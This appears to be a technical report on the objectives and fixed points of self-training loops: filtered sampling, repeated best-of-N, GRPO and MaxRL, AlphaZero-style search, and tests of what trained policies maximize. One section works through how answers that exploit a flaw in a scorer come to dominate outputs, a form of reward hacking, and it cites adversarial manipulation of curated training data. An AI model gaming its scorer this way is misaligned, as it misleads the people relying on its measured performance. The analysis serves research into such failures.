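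The policy π′ is also the closest, in KL divergence, to the starting policy π of all policies that are always correct. For any always-correct policy y, KL(y, π) equals KL(y, π′) + log(1/p), which is smallest when y = π′. With p = 4%, the minimum is 3.2 nats (the unit of KL divergence when logarithms are natural).

A real loop draws only a few samples per prompt. With four samples at p = 4%, there is an 85% chance that none is correct, in which case the model learns nothing from that prompt. It takes 25 samples on average to get the first correct one. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL*, a 2025 paper, makes this point about difficult prompts and relates the loop to expectation-maximization, a standard algorithm for fitting models with unobserved parts. Here the unobserved part is the reasoning that leads to the known answer.

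Expectation-maximization comes with a guarantee for networks that cannot copy the accepted samples exactly. If training produces the policy π_new with success probability p_new, Jensen's inequality gives

log p_new ≥ log p + Σ over correct a of [π(a)/p] · log[π_new(a)/π(a)]

The sum is the improvement in average log-likelihood on the accepted answers, which the training step is designed to increase. So if every prompt has equal weight, any new policy that fits the accepted answers better than the old one did also raises the average log success probability.

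### How correct answers can crowd each other out

The stable 75:25 split depends on exact copying. If the model instead matches the proportions of answers in m accepted samples, each round adds sampling noise, and an answer missing from the samples can't return. The probability that two random answers from the model differ is then multiplied on average by 1 − 1/m each round. With m = 16, this probability falls on average from 37.5% to about 20% in ten rounds, and eventually only one answer remains.

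Small gradient steps narrow the range of correct answers even without noise. Suppose the model has one adjustable score (a logit) for each answer, converts these to probabilities with a softmax, and is trained by gradient ascent on the success probability. Each correct answer's logit then rises in proportion to that answer's current probability, so the more common one gains faster. If two correct answers start at 3% and 1% and a single wrong answer starts at 96%, the more common correct answer makes up 91% of correct outputs when total success reaches 50%, and 98.9% when it reaches 99%.

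The model takes the same path if it follows the gradient of log p or of any other increasing function of p, because the choice of function changes only the speed. A network that shares weights between prompts will not match these exact numbers, but training can still favor some correct answers over others even when the verifier treats them all equally.

### Repeated best-of-N

When a scorer gives a number instead of a pass or fail, the loop can sample N answers and keep the one with the highest score. Assume no two answers tie, and let F(a) be the probability that a random answer from the model scores no higher than a. The best of N samples scores no higher than a exactly when all N do, which has probability F(a)^N. After the model copies this selection, F^N replaces F, and the next round raises it to the power N again.

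So k rounds of best-of-N give the same policy as one round of best-of-N^k, a fact that Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Faster WIND*, use to find the limit of the loop. Five rounds with N = 4 equal a single best-of-1,024, although the model never compares more than four answers at once. The KL divergence of best-of-N from the starting model is

log N − (N − 1)/N

which is 5.9 nats for N = 1,024.

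*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) bounds how often the selected answer beats a fresh one from the starting model. The N candidates and the fresh answer are N + 1 samples from the same model, and each is equally likely to be the best, so the win rate is at most N/(N + 1). With N = 4, this bound is 80% after one round and 99.9% after five. Further rounds barely change the win rate, but each one moves the policy another 1.4 nats (log 4) from the starting model.

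Yang and colleagues prove that the policy converges to the starting model restricted to its highest-scoring answers, which keep their original relative probabilities. The loop therefore maximizes the score among answers the starting model could already produce. Only the ranking of the scores matters, so cubing every score would change nothing.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, reach a similar conclusion for a less strict selection. They model people who look at K generated images and pick one with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the image's reward. If the next model trains only on the chosen images, the average of e^r rises in every round by at least

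[(K − 1)/K] · (variance of e^r) / (highest possible e^r)

The average reward can stop rising only when the variance of the reward is zero. In the limit, all the probability lies on outputs with the highest reward that the starting model could reach.

For very large K, one round is the exponential update with λ = 1, so after t rounds the policy maximizes expected r minus 1/t times its KL divergence from the starting model. Ferbach and colleagues point out that this is the standard objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback.

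### What happens to the scorer's mistakes

"Highest-scoring" includes answers that the scorer overrates. Suppose one answer in 1,000 from the starting model exploits a flaw in the scorer and outscores all honest answers. With N = 4, such answers spread as follows:

| Rounds | Equivalent single selection | Share of answers that exploit the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | best of 4 | 0.4% |
| 2 | best of 16 | 1.6% |
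| 3 | best of 64 | 6.2% |
| 4 | best of 256 | 23% |
| 5 | best of 1,024 | 64% |
| 6 | best of 4,096 | 98% |

Honest answers also improve for the first three rounds, and a small sample of outputs might contain no exploits, but two rounds later most outputs are exploits.

Ferbach and colleagues observed a subtler version with images. They started from a model trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and in each round generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500. The reward was the highest probability a classifier assigned to any class. This reward didn't specify a preferred class, but classifiers are more confident about some classes than others, and the class proportions became increasingly unequal. When the reward was instead the classifier's probability that the image showed an airplane, the model was producing almost only airplanes within ten rounds.

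Mixing the original images into the training data kept the classes roughly balanced, while the average reward rose and then leveled off. This mixing creates an anchor. Let s be the share of selected samples in the training data and let the rest come from a fixed reference distribution ρ. For very large K, setting the new policy equal to the old one shows that the fixed point maximizes

s · log(average of e^r under π) − (1 − s) · KL(ρ, π)

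The penalty has the same direction as AlphaZero's. With a right-or-wrong verifier, the success probability replaces the average of e^r. If half the data comes from a starting model that is right 4% of the time, the success rate converges to 52% instead of 100%.

For finite K, Ferbach and colleagues bound the distance from the reference when s, the share of selected samples, is below 1/K. With K = 4 and 10% selected samples, the KL divergence never exceeds 0.41 nats. Mixing in reference data limits the damage from a bad selection rule but does not correct the rule. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), attackers manipulated which images the loop kept, and adding a limited amount of real data did not prevent the harm.

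Yang and colleagues analyse a different anchor, which averages the log probabilities of the selected answers, the current model and the starting model. The loop converges to an equilibrium policy that maximizes the expected logarithm of the chance that its answer scores at least as high as one from a copy of itself, minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. If scores have no ties and β is above 1, this policy is best-of-[β/(β − 1)], which is best-of-2 for β = 2 and best-of-11 for β = 1.1. When β is 1 or below, the anchor only slows the loop's convergence to the highest scores.

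These results also assume that the scorer stays the same. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) studies people whose tastes shift in response to what the model produces. The loop then has no fixed reward to maximize, and the preferences can drift while the outputs lose diversity.

### Selecting for luck

Best-of-N can also lower a model's average score when the score is a random outcome, such as the profit from a trade. Suppose a model chooses equally often between an action that always earns 1 and a gamble that earns 10 with probability 5% and otherwise nothing. The gamble earns 0.5 on average. But among 100 samples, there is a 92% chance that at least one gamble pays off, and best-of-100 keeps that sample. After one round the model gambles 92% of the time, and after two rounds 99%. Its average earnings fall from 0.75 towards 0.5.

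More samples make this worse. With fewer than 20 samples per round, a rare gamble dies out. Between 21 and 88, the loop settles on a mixture, and from 89 upwards the gamble takes over completely. The loop maximizes the chance of having the best result in a large group rather than the average result. AlphaZero's search avoids this by averaging the outcomes beneath each move before it compares moves. A language-model loop can do the same by running each action several times and ranking the actions by their average results.

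Pass/fail filtering does not reward luck in this way. Each round multiplies an action's share by its probability of passing and then rescales, so reliable actions gain on unreliable ones. One round no longer completes the process, though. Across many four-option questions, blind guesses pass 25% of the time, while sound reasoning might pass 90%. If a model starts with an even mix of the two and learns from whatever passes, guesses still make up 22% of its answers after one round and 7% after two.

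### Three objectives across many prompts

When one network cannot fit every prompt perfectly, the weight on each prompt is part of the objective, as the weight on each position was in a board game. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that several popular methods maximize the average over prompts of h(p), where p is the success probability on a prompt and h is an increasing function that depends on the method.

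Write ∇ for the slope with respect to the network's weights. The derivation uses the identity π(a) ∇log π(a) = ∇π(a):

- REINFORCE, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, adds up ∇log π(a) over the correct samples and divides by the total number of samples. The expected result is Σ π(a) ∇log π(a) over correct answers, which equals ∇p. So h(p) = p.
- A filtered loop that averages over the correct samples for each prompt divides by the number of correct samples instead. A correct answer a appears among them with probability π(a)/p, so the expected step is ∇p/p, the slope of log p.
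- GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1, subtracts the average reward for the prompt and divides by the standard deviation. For large groups, the standard deviation is close to √(p(1 − p)), and ∇p/√(p(1 − p)) is the slope of 2 arcsin √p.

The weight h′(p) gives the value of a small increase in success at each level of difficulty:

| Method | h(p) | p = 1% | p = 10% | p = 50% | p = 90% |
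|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | p | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 2 arcsin √p | 10 | 3.3 | 2 | 3.3 |
| Average over correct samples | log p | 100 | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |

With finitely many samples, the last row overstates the weight on hard prompts. If the loop draws N samples and skips a prompt when none is correct, the weight is [1 − (1 − p)^N]/p. *ANCORA* (2026) explains that the numerator is the probability of getting at least one correct sample. At p = 1% and N = 16 the weight is 15 instead of 100, and at N = 1 the method is the same as REINFORCE. The number of samples therefore affects both what the loop maximizes and how noisy its steps are.

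A filtered loop maximizes the logarithm of the success probability only if it also averages within each prompt. RAFT, as Xiong and colleagues define it, sums the log-likelihood over all accepted answers, so a prompt with eight accepted answers counts eight times as much as a prompt with one. The first gradient step on that sum from the current model has the same direction as REINFORCE's, so the objective it raises is the average success probability, not its logarithm. A filtered loop's objective therefore depends on whether the code divides by the number of accepted answers per prompt or caps that number.

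Suppose a network can reach success rates of either 90% and 10% on two prompts, or 40% on both. REINFORCE maximizes the average success rate, which is higher for the uneven option (50% against 40%). The log objective is higher for the even option, because the product of the success rates is 0.16 rather than 0.09. The arcsine objective, like REINFORCE's, is higher for the uneven option (1.57 against 1.37).

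The better option depends on how people will use the model. With one attempt per problem, the uneven option solves more problems. With ten attempts and a checker that can pick out a correct answer, the even option solves 99% of the problems and the uneven option solves 83%.

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any transformation h over plain success probability. If the model is expressive enough and training finds the global optimum, every increasing h gives the same result, with all the probability on correct answers for every prompt. They compare the debate to choosing between two standard losses for a classifier, and accept that h may affect the path training takes. Their argument is correct, but it applies only if raising success on one prompt doesn't require lowering it on another. A deployed network that is limited in size or stopped training early still has trade-offs between prompts.

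The path matters most for prompts that the model almost never solves. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) considers rewards based on the probability the model assigns to a known reference answer. When that probability starts near zero, using it directly as the reward produces no learning, but using its logarithm still gives a usable signal. When it starts reasonably high, the two rewards should behave alike. Taking the logarithm does not help a loop that must find correct answers by sampling, because the logarithm's large weight has no effect until a correct sample appears.

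### Filtering compared with reinforcement learning

*Beyond Human Data* (2023) tested the filtered loop, under the name ReST-EM, on mathematics and programming problems. The loop produced significant gains with little compute compared with pretraining and did not make the models worse at other tasks, but it required some care to avoid overfitting. A gap remained between the model's accuracy and its pass@K, the chance that at least one of K samples is correct. Exact filtering would close that gap on the training prompts in a single round. Accuracy on new problems depends on how well the network generalizes, which the fixed-point calculation doesn't cover.

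Xiong and colleagues compared filtering with reinforcement learning, sampling four answers per prompt from a set of about 860,000 mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy on three benchmarks:

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

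RAFT++ still trains only on correct answers, but it corrects for changes in the model during a batch and limits the size of each update. It learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 rounds. Then its entropy settled at a low level, its progress slowed, and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues conclude that training on wrong answers helps preserve exploration. A change to the update limits that kept entropy higher also improved RAFT++ late in training, which supports their explanation.

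They also tested GRPO's components separately on the LLaMA model. Most of its advantage over REINFORCE came from ignoring prompts on which every sample was wrong. Dividing by the standard deviation, which is the source of the arcsine objective, added little. Xiong and colleagues gave wrong answers a reward of −1. With this reward, dropping the all-wrong prompts reduces the expected weight of a hard prompt by at most half, so the gain probably came from less noisy updates rather than a better objective. These results support Davis and Recht's view that the choice of h matters little, at least for single-sample accuracy.

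*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found larger differences. Its method, MaxRL, averages over the correct samples for each prompt, so it targets log p as closely as the number of samples allows. The paper derives the connection to repeated sampling by expanding the logarithm:

log p = −Σ over k ≥ 1 of (1 − p)^k / k

Here (1 − p)^k is the probability that k samples all fail. The slope of log p is therefore the slope of pass@1, plus half the slope of pass@2, plus a third of the slope of pass@3, and so on. REINFORCE keeps only the first term, and MaxRL with N samples keeps the first N. (Its practical version also subtracts the average reward and ends up with N − 1.)

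In experiments with one million different mazes, a small network trained by MaxRL with 4 samples per maze beat one trained by RLOO, a lower-noise form of REINFORCE, with 128. MaxRL with 16 samples also beat GRPO with 128. The mazes were nearly always new, so overfitting to repeated examples can't explain the difference. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a 360-million-parameter model trained for up to 50 passes over the same data. RLOO and GRPO reached their best single-sample accuracy after about 10 passes, but their pass@k for larger k fell far below the untrained model's. MaxRL was slower at first, overtook both after about 30 passes, and kept pass@k above the starting level for much of the run.

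The largest experiments trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with 16 samples per prompt. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO in single-sample accuracy on four benchmarks. It also had better pass@k than both GRPO and the untrained model in 7 of 8 comparisons. GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many samples to reach the same pass@k.

Pass@k falls when the model can no longer solve some prompts at all. This differs from one correct answer crowding out another, which does not lower the success probability. On the training prompts, GRPO and RLOO pushed success rates towards 0 or 1, while MaxRL kept them spread out. This is what we would expect if the network gives up success on hard prompts to gain it on easy ones, as in the choice between success rates of 90% and 10% on two prompts or 40% on both. The paper also suggests that GRPO's rising weight on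 nearly solved prompts contributes to the fall in pass@k. None of the runs reached the optimum at which Davis and Recht's argument applies, so both papers can be right.

Discarding prompts by difficulty also changes h. *ReNCE* (Zhang and Stratos, 2026) trains a model to prefer its best answers over the rest, using only prompts on which at most half of eight samples are correct. It permanently removes a prompt once more than 80% of its samples succeed. Raising success on a prompt from 60% to 90% therefore adds almost nothing to the objective, even though it would raise average accuracy. The 4-billion-parameter model still averaged 63.0% over six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 60.3% for GRPO and 61.8% for an improved version of GRPO. The reported standard deviations are between 6.6 and 9.6 points, so the ranking is uncertain.

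### AlphaProof and the cost of each step

When the verifier can check partial work, a language model can also use tree search. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a formal language whose checker accepts only valid proofs. Its network suggests the next proof steps and estimates how much work remains, and an AlphaZero-style search explores the suggestions. The network then trains on the proofs and disproofs the search completes. In July 2024, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaProof had solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad.

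AlphaProof's checker prevents the scorer errors described above, because an invalid proof never counts as a success. According to Google DeepMind's 2025 *Nature* paper, each proof step has a reward of −1, and when a goal splits into several subgoals, the longest branch determines the return. AlphaProof is therefore trained to find proofs whose longest branch is short, not just any valid proof.

Penalizing each step can also favor a less reliable approach. Suppose one approach finishes in 5 steps 90% of the time and otherwise fails at a 100-step limit, while another always finishes in 20. The first averages 14.5 steps, so it has the higher return, but a pass/fail filter would favor the second. This conflict matters less when a search can abandon a failing line and try the second approach, but it still affects which approach the network learns to suggest first.

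Distilling a tree search into a language model does not always create a loop. Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, trained separate game-playing programs, converted their searches into written explanations, and trained a language model on them. The model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.1% to 36.6%, although the training data contained only board games. The language model never guides the search, so improving it does not change its training targets. Because it is trained to imitate a fixed teacher, there is no fixed point to solve for.

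## Testing what a trained policy maximizes

The calculations so far predict a loop's fixed point from its components. One can check the prediction on a trained network by measuring what search still adds to it, comparing its moves with exact solutions, finding decisions where two candidate objectives imply different moves, and retraining with an altered evaluator. As before, worked numbers without a named source are this report's own, as is the design of the retraining experiment.

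### How much search still adds

To check whether the final network is near a fixed point, we can run the search that trained it, with the same number of simulations and the same root noise, since both can affect the fixed point. We can then measure the KL divergence between the network's probabilities and the search output over a large sample of positions, and play the network with search against the network alone. Near a fixed point in Huszár's sense, search barely changes the probabilities and adds almost no strength.

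A large gain rules out that kind of fixed point, and more training helps show why. If the network keeps changing, the loop hasn't converged. If it has stopped changing, projection is probably undoing the improvement each round, and training a larger network on the same search outputs shows whether the network's size was the limit.

AlphaGo Zero rated 2,130 Elo points higher with search than without it, which corresponds to odds of about 200,000 to 1 under the Elo formula. Silver and colleagues report that the raw network, which always played its most probable move, rated 3,055. That is slightly below the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, the program that used search to beat the European champion in 2015.

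More recently, *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) tested the program on Go endgames that an exact solver can handle. On 22 hard problems, a strong network found a correct move 58% of the time alone and 74% with a 100-visit search. On 126 easier positions, search raised its accuracy from 94% to 98%. These figures measure accuracy on chosen positions and can't be converted to Elo, but they show that search still corrected some of the network's mistakes. Much larger searches, of up to 102,400 visits, did not reliably help on these problems, as the strong network's success rate rose at first and then fell.

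The search can be as short as one move. For the chess program Leela Chess Zero, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reports that the policy network alone plays worse than trying every legal move and choosing the one with the best value estimate. Leela's policy therefore does not fully maximize even its own evaluator's one-step score. A bot using only a Leela policy network still passed a 2600 rating on the chess site Lichess, so strong play is not evidence that a policy has reached a fixed point.

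### When a small gain is misleading

When search adds little to a trained policy, the policy may be nearly optimal, or the search may be unable to find the improvements that remain. In Nim, for example, a value network that can't distinguish between positions can't guide the search. Studies of MuZero, which searches in a learned model of its environment, show how hard it can be to tell these two explanations apart.

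In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) trained versions of MuZero that used search for different purposes. They tested eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, 9×9 Go and the puzzle game Sokoban, with ten runs per task. On their scale, 0% is the performance of a randomly initialized policy and 100% is that of full MuZero.

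| Use of full tree search | Median score |
|---|---|
| None (one-step lookahead for the policy targets) | 46.7% |
| Policy targets only | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions during training only | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, plus choosing actions at test time | 100% |

The network had therefore absorbed most of the benefit of search by the end of training. In a separate test that left out Go, removing search from fully trained programs lowered performance by only 7.4 percentage points. Search at test time helped strongly only in Go and Acrobot, a task of swinging up a two-link pendulum. Searching only two steps ahead during training gave reasonable results even in Go and Sokoban.

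Increasing the test-time search to 625 simulations lowered the median score by 4.7 points compared with the ordinary budget. Replacing the learned model with the real simulator raised the median by only about 2 points, which might suggest that the policies had little left to gain.

But when Hamrick and colleagues replaced tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action regardless of its prior, performance collapsed even with the real simulator, so the cause must have been the value network. They conclude that its errors are more likely to be large for actions the policy rarely takes. Ordinary tree search mostly avoids those actions because the prior gives them low probability. It can therefore leave a policy almost unchanged without properly comparing the alternatives.

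He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured this problem in the learned model. They trained 30 programs each on Cart Pole (balancing a pole) and Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. From states that each program visited, they ran every sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, or four in the other two tasks, and compared the predicted rewards with the real ones. Errors were larger for sequences that the program was less likely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also had large errors for the better policies that the same programs learned later.

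To test how much policy improvement the learned model could support, they replaced the value network with random rollouts and ran the search in either the learned model or the real environment. With a uniform prior, search in the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the trained prior, it improved on the raw policy in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but by much less than search in the real environment did. In Breakout, it did not improve on the raw policy. The search-gain test is therefore worth repeating with the real simulator when a program uses a learned model. If the gain becomes much larger, the policy had room to improve and the learned model was limiting the measured gain.

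*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) later trained MuZero with an extra network that turns its internal states back into game images. In two board games and three Atari games, the model's predictions became less accurate the further ahead it ran, especially in Atari. MuZero still played well because planning made up for many of the errors, but very large search trees again reduced its strength. A search-gain test should therefore cover several search budgets, because a large one may show no gain where a smaller one would.

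### Comparing moves with exact solutions

A network and its search can share a mistake, and comparing them will not reveal it. In chess, one can check both against endgame tablebases, which give the exact result of every position with up to seven pieces. Leela suits this test because it learns from the same training targets as AlphaZero, as *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes.

Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela on every nontrivial position in nine endings with three or four pieces. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. The weak network came from very early in training and the strong one from much later in the same run. Adding up their counts for the six four-piece endings, about 20.6 million positions, gives these error rates:

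| Network | Policy alone | With 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10.0% | 0.83% |
| Strong | 0.23% | 0.0035% |

Training moved the policy much closer to one that is optimal for the result of the game. But search still removed 98.5% of the strong network's mistakes, so the network had not reached the point where search adds nothing. This test weights every position equally, however rare it is in self-play, so it is stricter than playing matches.

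Search also introduced some mistakes. In one position, the strong network gave a winning pawn move a probability of 35.6% and a king move that only draws 34.8%. The value network rated the king move higher, and the search chose it at every budget up to 1,600 simulations. The search settled on the winning move only after about 2,700 simulations.

*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) extended the comparison to a sample of five-piece endings, using a version of Leela matched in strength to another program. In the difficult ending of king, bishop and knight against king and pawn, Leela's policy alone chose a move that gave up the win in 3.4% of won positions.

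A policy with no mistakes by this definition could still fail to win. In a won chess position, it might move its king back and forth, preserving the win with each move, until the fifty-move rule makes the game a draw. Playing positions out to the end tests for this. Husna and Müller had KataGo play theoretically won Go endgames against their exact solver. With 500 visits per move, KataGo kept the win in 90.8% of the endgames in one set.

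Counting mistakes also can't distinguish a program that maximizes its chance of winning from one that tries to win as quickly as possible. Haque and colleagues used a tablebase that records the distance to checkmate, so the data for that comparison exist, but they leave the study of moves that keep the win but delay it to future work.

### Decisions that separate wins from points

We can distinguish two candidate objectives by finding decisions where they recommend different actions. AlphaGo Zero's reward depends only on who wins. Points beyond those needed to win don't increase this reward, and programs trained this way are known for giving up points when they are safely ahead. Wu gave KataGo an additional, smaller reward for a better score, which encourages it to keep playing for points.

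Suppose one move wins 95% of the time with an average margin of 1 point, and another wins 90% of the time with an average margin of 20. A program that maximizes wins should choose the first, and one that maximizes the margin should choose the second. If the objective is the win probability plus w times the margin, the second move is better when w exceeds 0.05/19, or about 0.0026 per point. Testing many such pairs narrows down w. The win rates and margins must come from games that the program itself plays after each move, because its evaluator learns to predict those outcomes.

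Positions where both moves certainly win are less useful. Both moves have the same value in a loop that maximizes wins, so the loop keeps whatever preference the earlier network had and may play for points by accident. Early in a game, a bigger lead protects against later mistakes, so both objectives favor it.

One result from Husna and Müller does not show whether KataGo maximizes wins or points. They compared how often KataGo found any optimal move with how often it found a move of the highest incentive, a measure from combinatorial game theory of how much a move improves the position. On one set of 125 positions, the strong network with 100 visits found an optimal move 98% of the time and a highest-incentive move 85% of the time. They suggest that KataGo focuses on finding any win. But the original problems were half-point wins with perfect play, and half a point is the smallest possible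 winning margin. Every winning move in such a position also achieves the best possible score, so a program that maximized points would not favor one winning move over another either.

### Altering the evaluator and retraining

A well-trained evaluator agrees with real outcomes, so behavior alone can't show which of them the policy follows. An experiment can make them disagree and retrain the policy. A grid small enough for exact calculation allows precise predictions:

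1. **Environment.** Use an 8×8 grid with no inner walls. The agent starts in one corner, and exits A and B are in the two neighboring corners, each seven steps away. Leaving by A pays 1 and leaving by B pays 0.2. Moving into the edge leaves the agent in place. The discount factor is 0.95, and episodes stop after 100 steps.
2. **Altered evaluator.** Calculate the optimal values for a false version of the grid in which B pays 2. Use them as the evaluator's initial scores. They favor B from every cell.
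3. **Loop.** In each round, score every two-step plan from every cell, using real rewards plus the discounted evaluator score of the final cell. Divide the target probability equally among the best first moves and copy it into a table.
4. **Conditions.** Freeze the evaluator in one version. In another, refit it after each round to complete real returns, starting episodes from every cell. As a control, run a third version in which B pays 2 in both the search and the evaluator's training.
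5. **Measurement.** Run each version until the policy stops changing. Record which exit it reaches from the starting corner and the return under the original rewards.

The predicted results are:

| Version | Final behavior | Original return |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen evaluator | Goes to B but never enters | 0 |
| Refitted evaluator | Leaves by A | 0.74 |
| Reward changed throughout | Leaves by B | 0.15 |

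With the frozen evaluator, the agent stays outside B because the search uses the real reward for entering. Entering gives a reward of 0.2, while staying next to the exit for two more steps scores 0.95² × 2, or about 1.8. Refitting the evaluator removes the false score, and the earlier proof then guarantees that the resulting policy is optimal for the real rewards. If the refitted agent still ends up near B, the values were not learned correctly, and checking them cell by cell will show where.

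Search depth provides another check. From the starting corner, leaving by A is worth 0.735, while a plan of h steps that ends next to B scores 2 × 0.95^h. The frozen version should therefore switch to A when the search reaches 20 steps. (With only 64 cells, applying the one-step lookahead T repeatedly gives the result without listing the plans.)

After the exact version, the next step is to repeat the experiment with a neural network and tree search, using at least ten random seeds and swapping the exits in half the runs. Any departure from the table then comes from the approximations. *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes* (Tamassia and Böhmer, 2025) gives suitable starting settings for 8×8 mazes: two hidden layers of 64 units, 64 simulations per move and 100 to 150 training iterations. Its value targets use two real rewards and then the network's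 own estimate, so the refitted version would need complete returns instead.

Their experiment covers part of this design. They trained AlphaZero on a maze with openings in two walls, then moved the openings and tested the old network without retraining it. When both openings switched sides, standard AlphaZero failed even with a relatively large search budget, although its search used the new maze's true layout. A greedier search of 512 nodes kept planning towards one corner, and got past the obstacle only after they stopped it from revisiting cells within a plan. So the old network's outdated scores can dominate a search even when the search has the correct rules. Because they did not retrain the network, the test does not show where the loop would settle.

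Other studies also cover only parts of the comparison. Boige and colleagues replaced AlphaZero's evaluator but kept its policy network, and Ferbach and colleagues showed that image models followed a fixed classifier's scores over repeated training. It is unclear whether anyone has run the full experiment, with both frozen and refitted versions of the same false evaluator.

### Objectives that predict the same actions

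Some objectives have the same optimal actions in every situation, so no behavioral test can distinguish them. In the original two-state example (γ = 0.9), the reward is 1 for staying in A, 4 for staying in B and 0 for moving. We can assign B a potential of 10 and A a potential of 0, then add 0.9 times the next state's potential minus the current state's potential to every reward. The reward is then 9 for moving from A to B, 3 for staying in B and −10 for moving from B to A.

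The best policy is the same under the new rewards, even though they seem mainly to reward moving to B. Over a whole sequence, each potential added at one step cancels at the next, leaving only the starting state's potential. Every policy's return from B therefore falls by 10, and every return from A stays the same. This holds for any transition rule, so as long as the rewards and discount factor stay fixed, changing the environment wouldn't distinguish the two sets of rewards, and the only way to find out which set the program used is to read the training code.

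An entropy bonus creates a similar ambiguity. The fixed-point policy is proportional to exp(q/τ), where τ is the temperature, so doubling all the rewards and τ together leaves the policy unchanged. We can therefore infer the size of the rewards from behavior only relative to τ.

When several mechanisms could explain the same policy, changing the training settings can help distinguish them. Suppose a network gives 10% of its probability to a move that is slightly worse. The loop may not have converged, or root noise, an entropy bonus or a limited network may be keeping the move in use. If the share falls towards zero with more training at the same settings, the loop had not converged. If it stays at 10% but falls when the loop retrains with more simulations, root noise is a likely cause, because its penalty weakens as the search budget grows. An entropy bonus of fixed weight would keep the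 share unchanged with a larger search budget or a larger network. A larger network would lower the share if the smaller one could not tell the position apart from others where the move is good.
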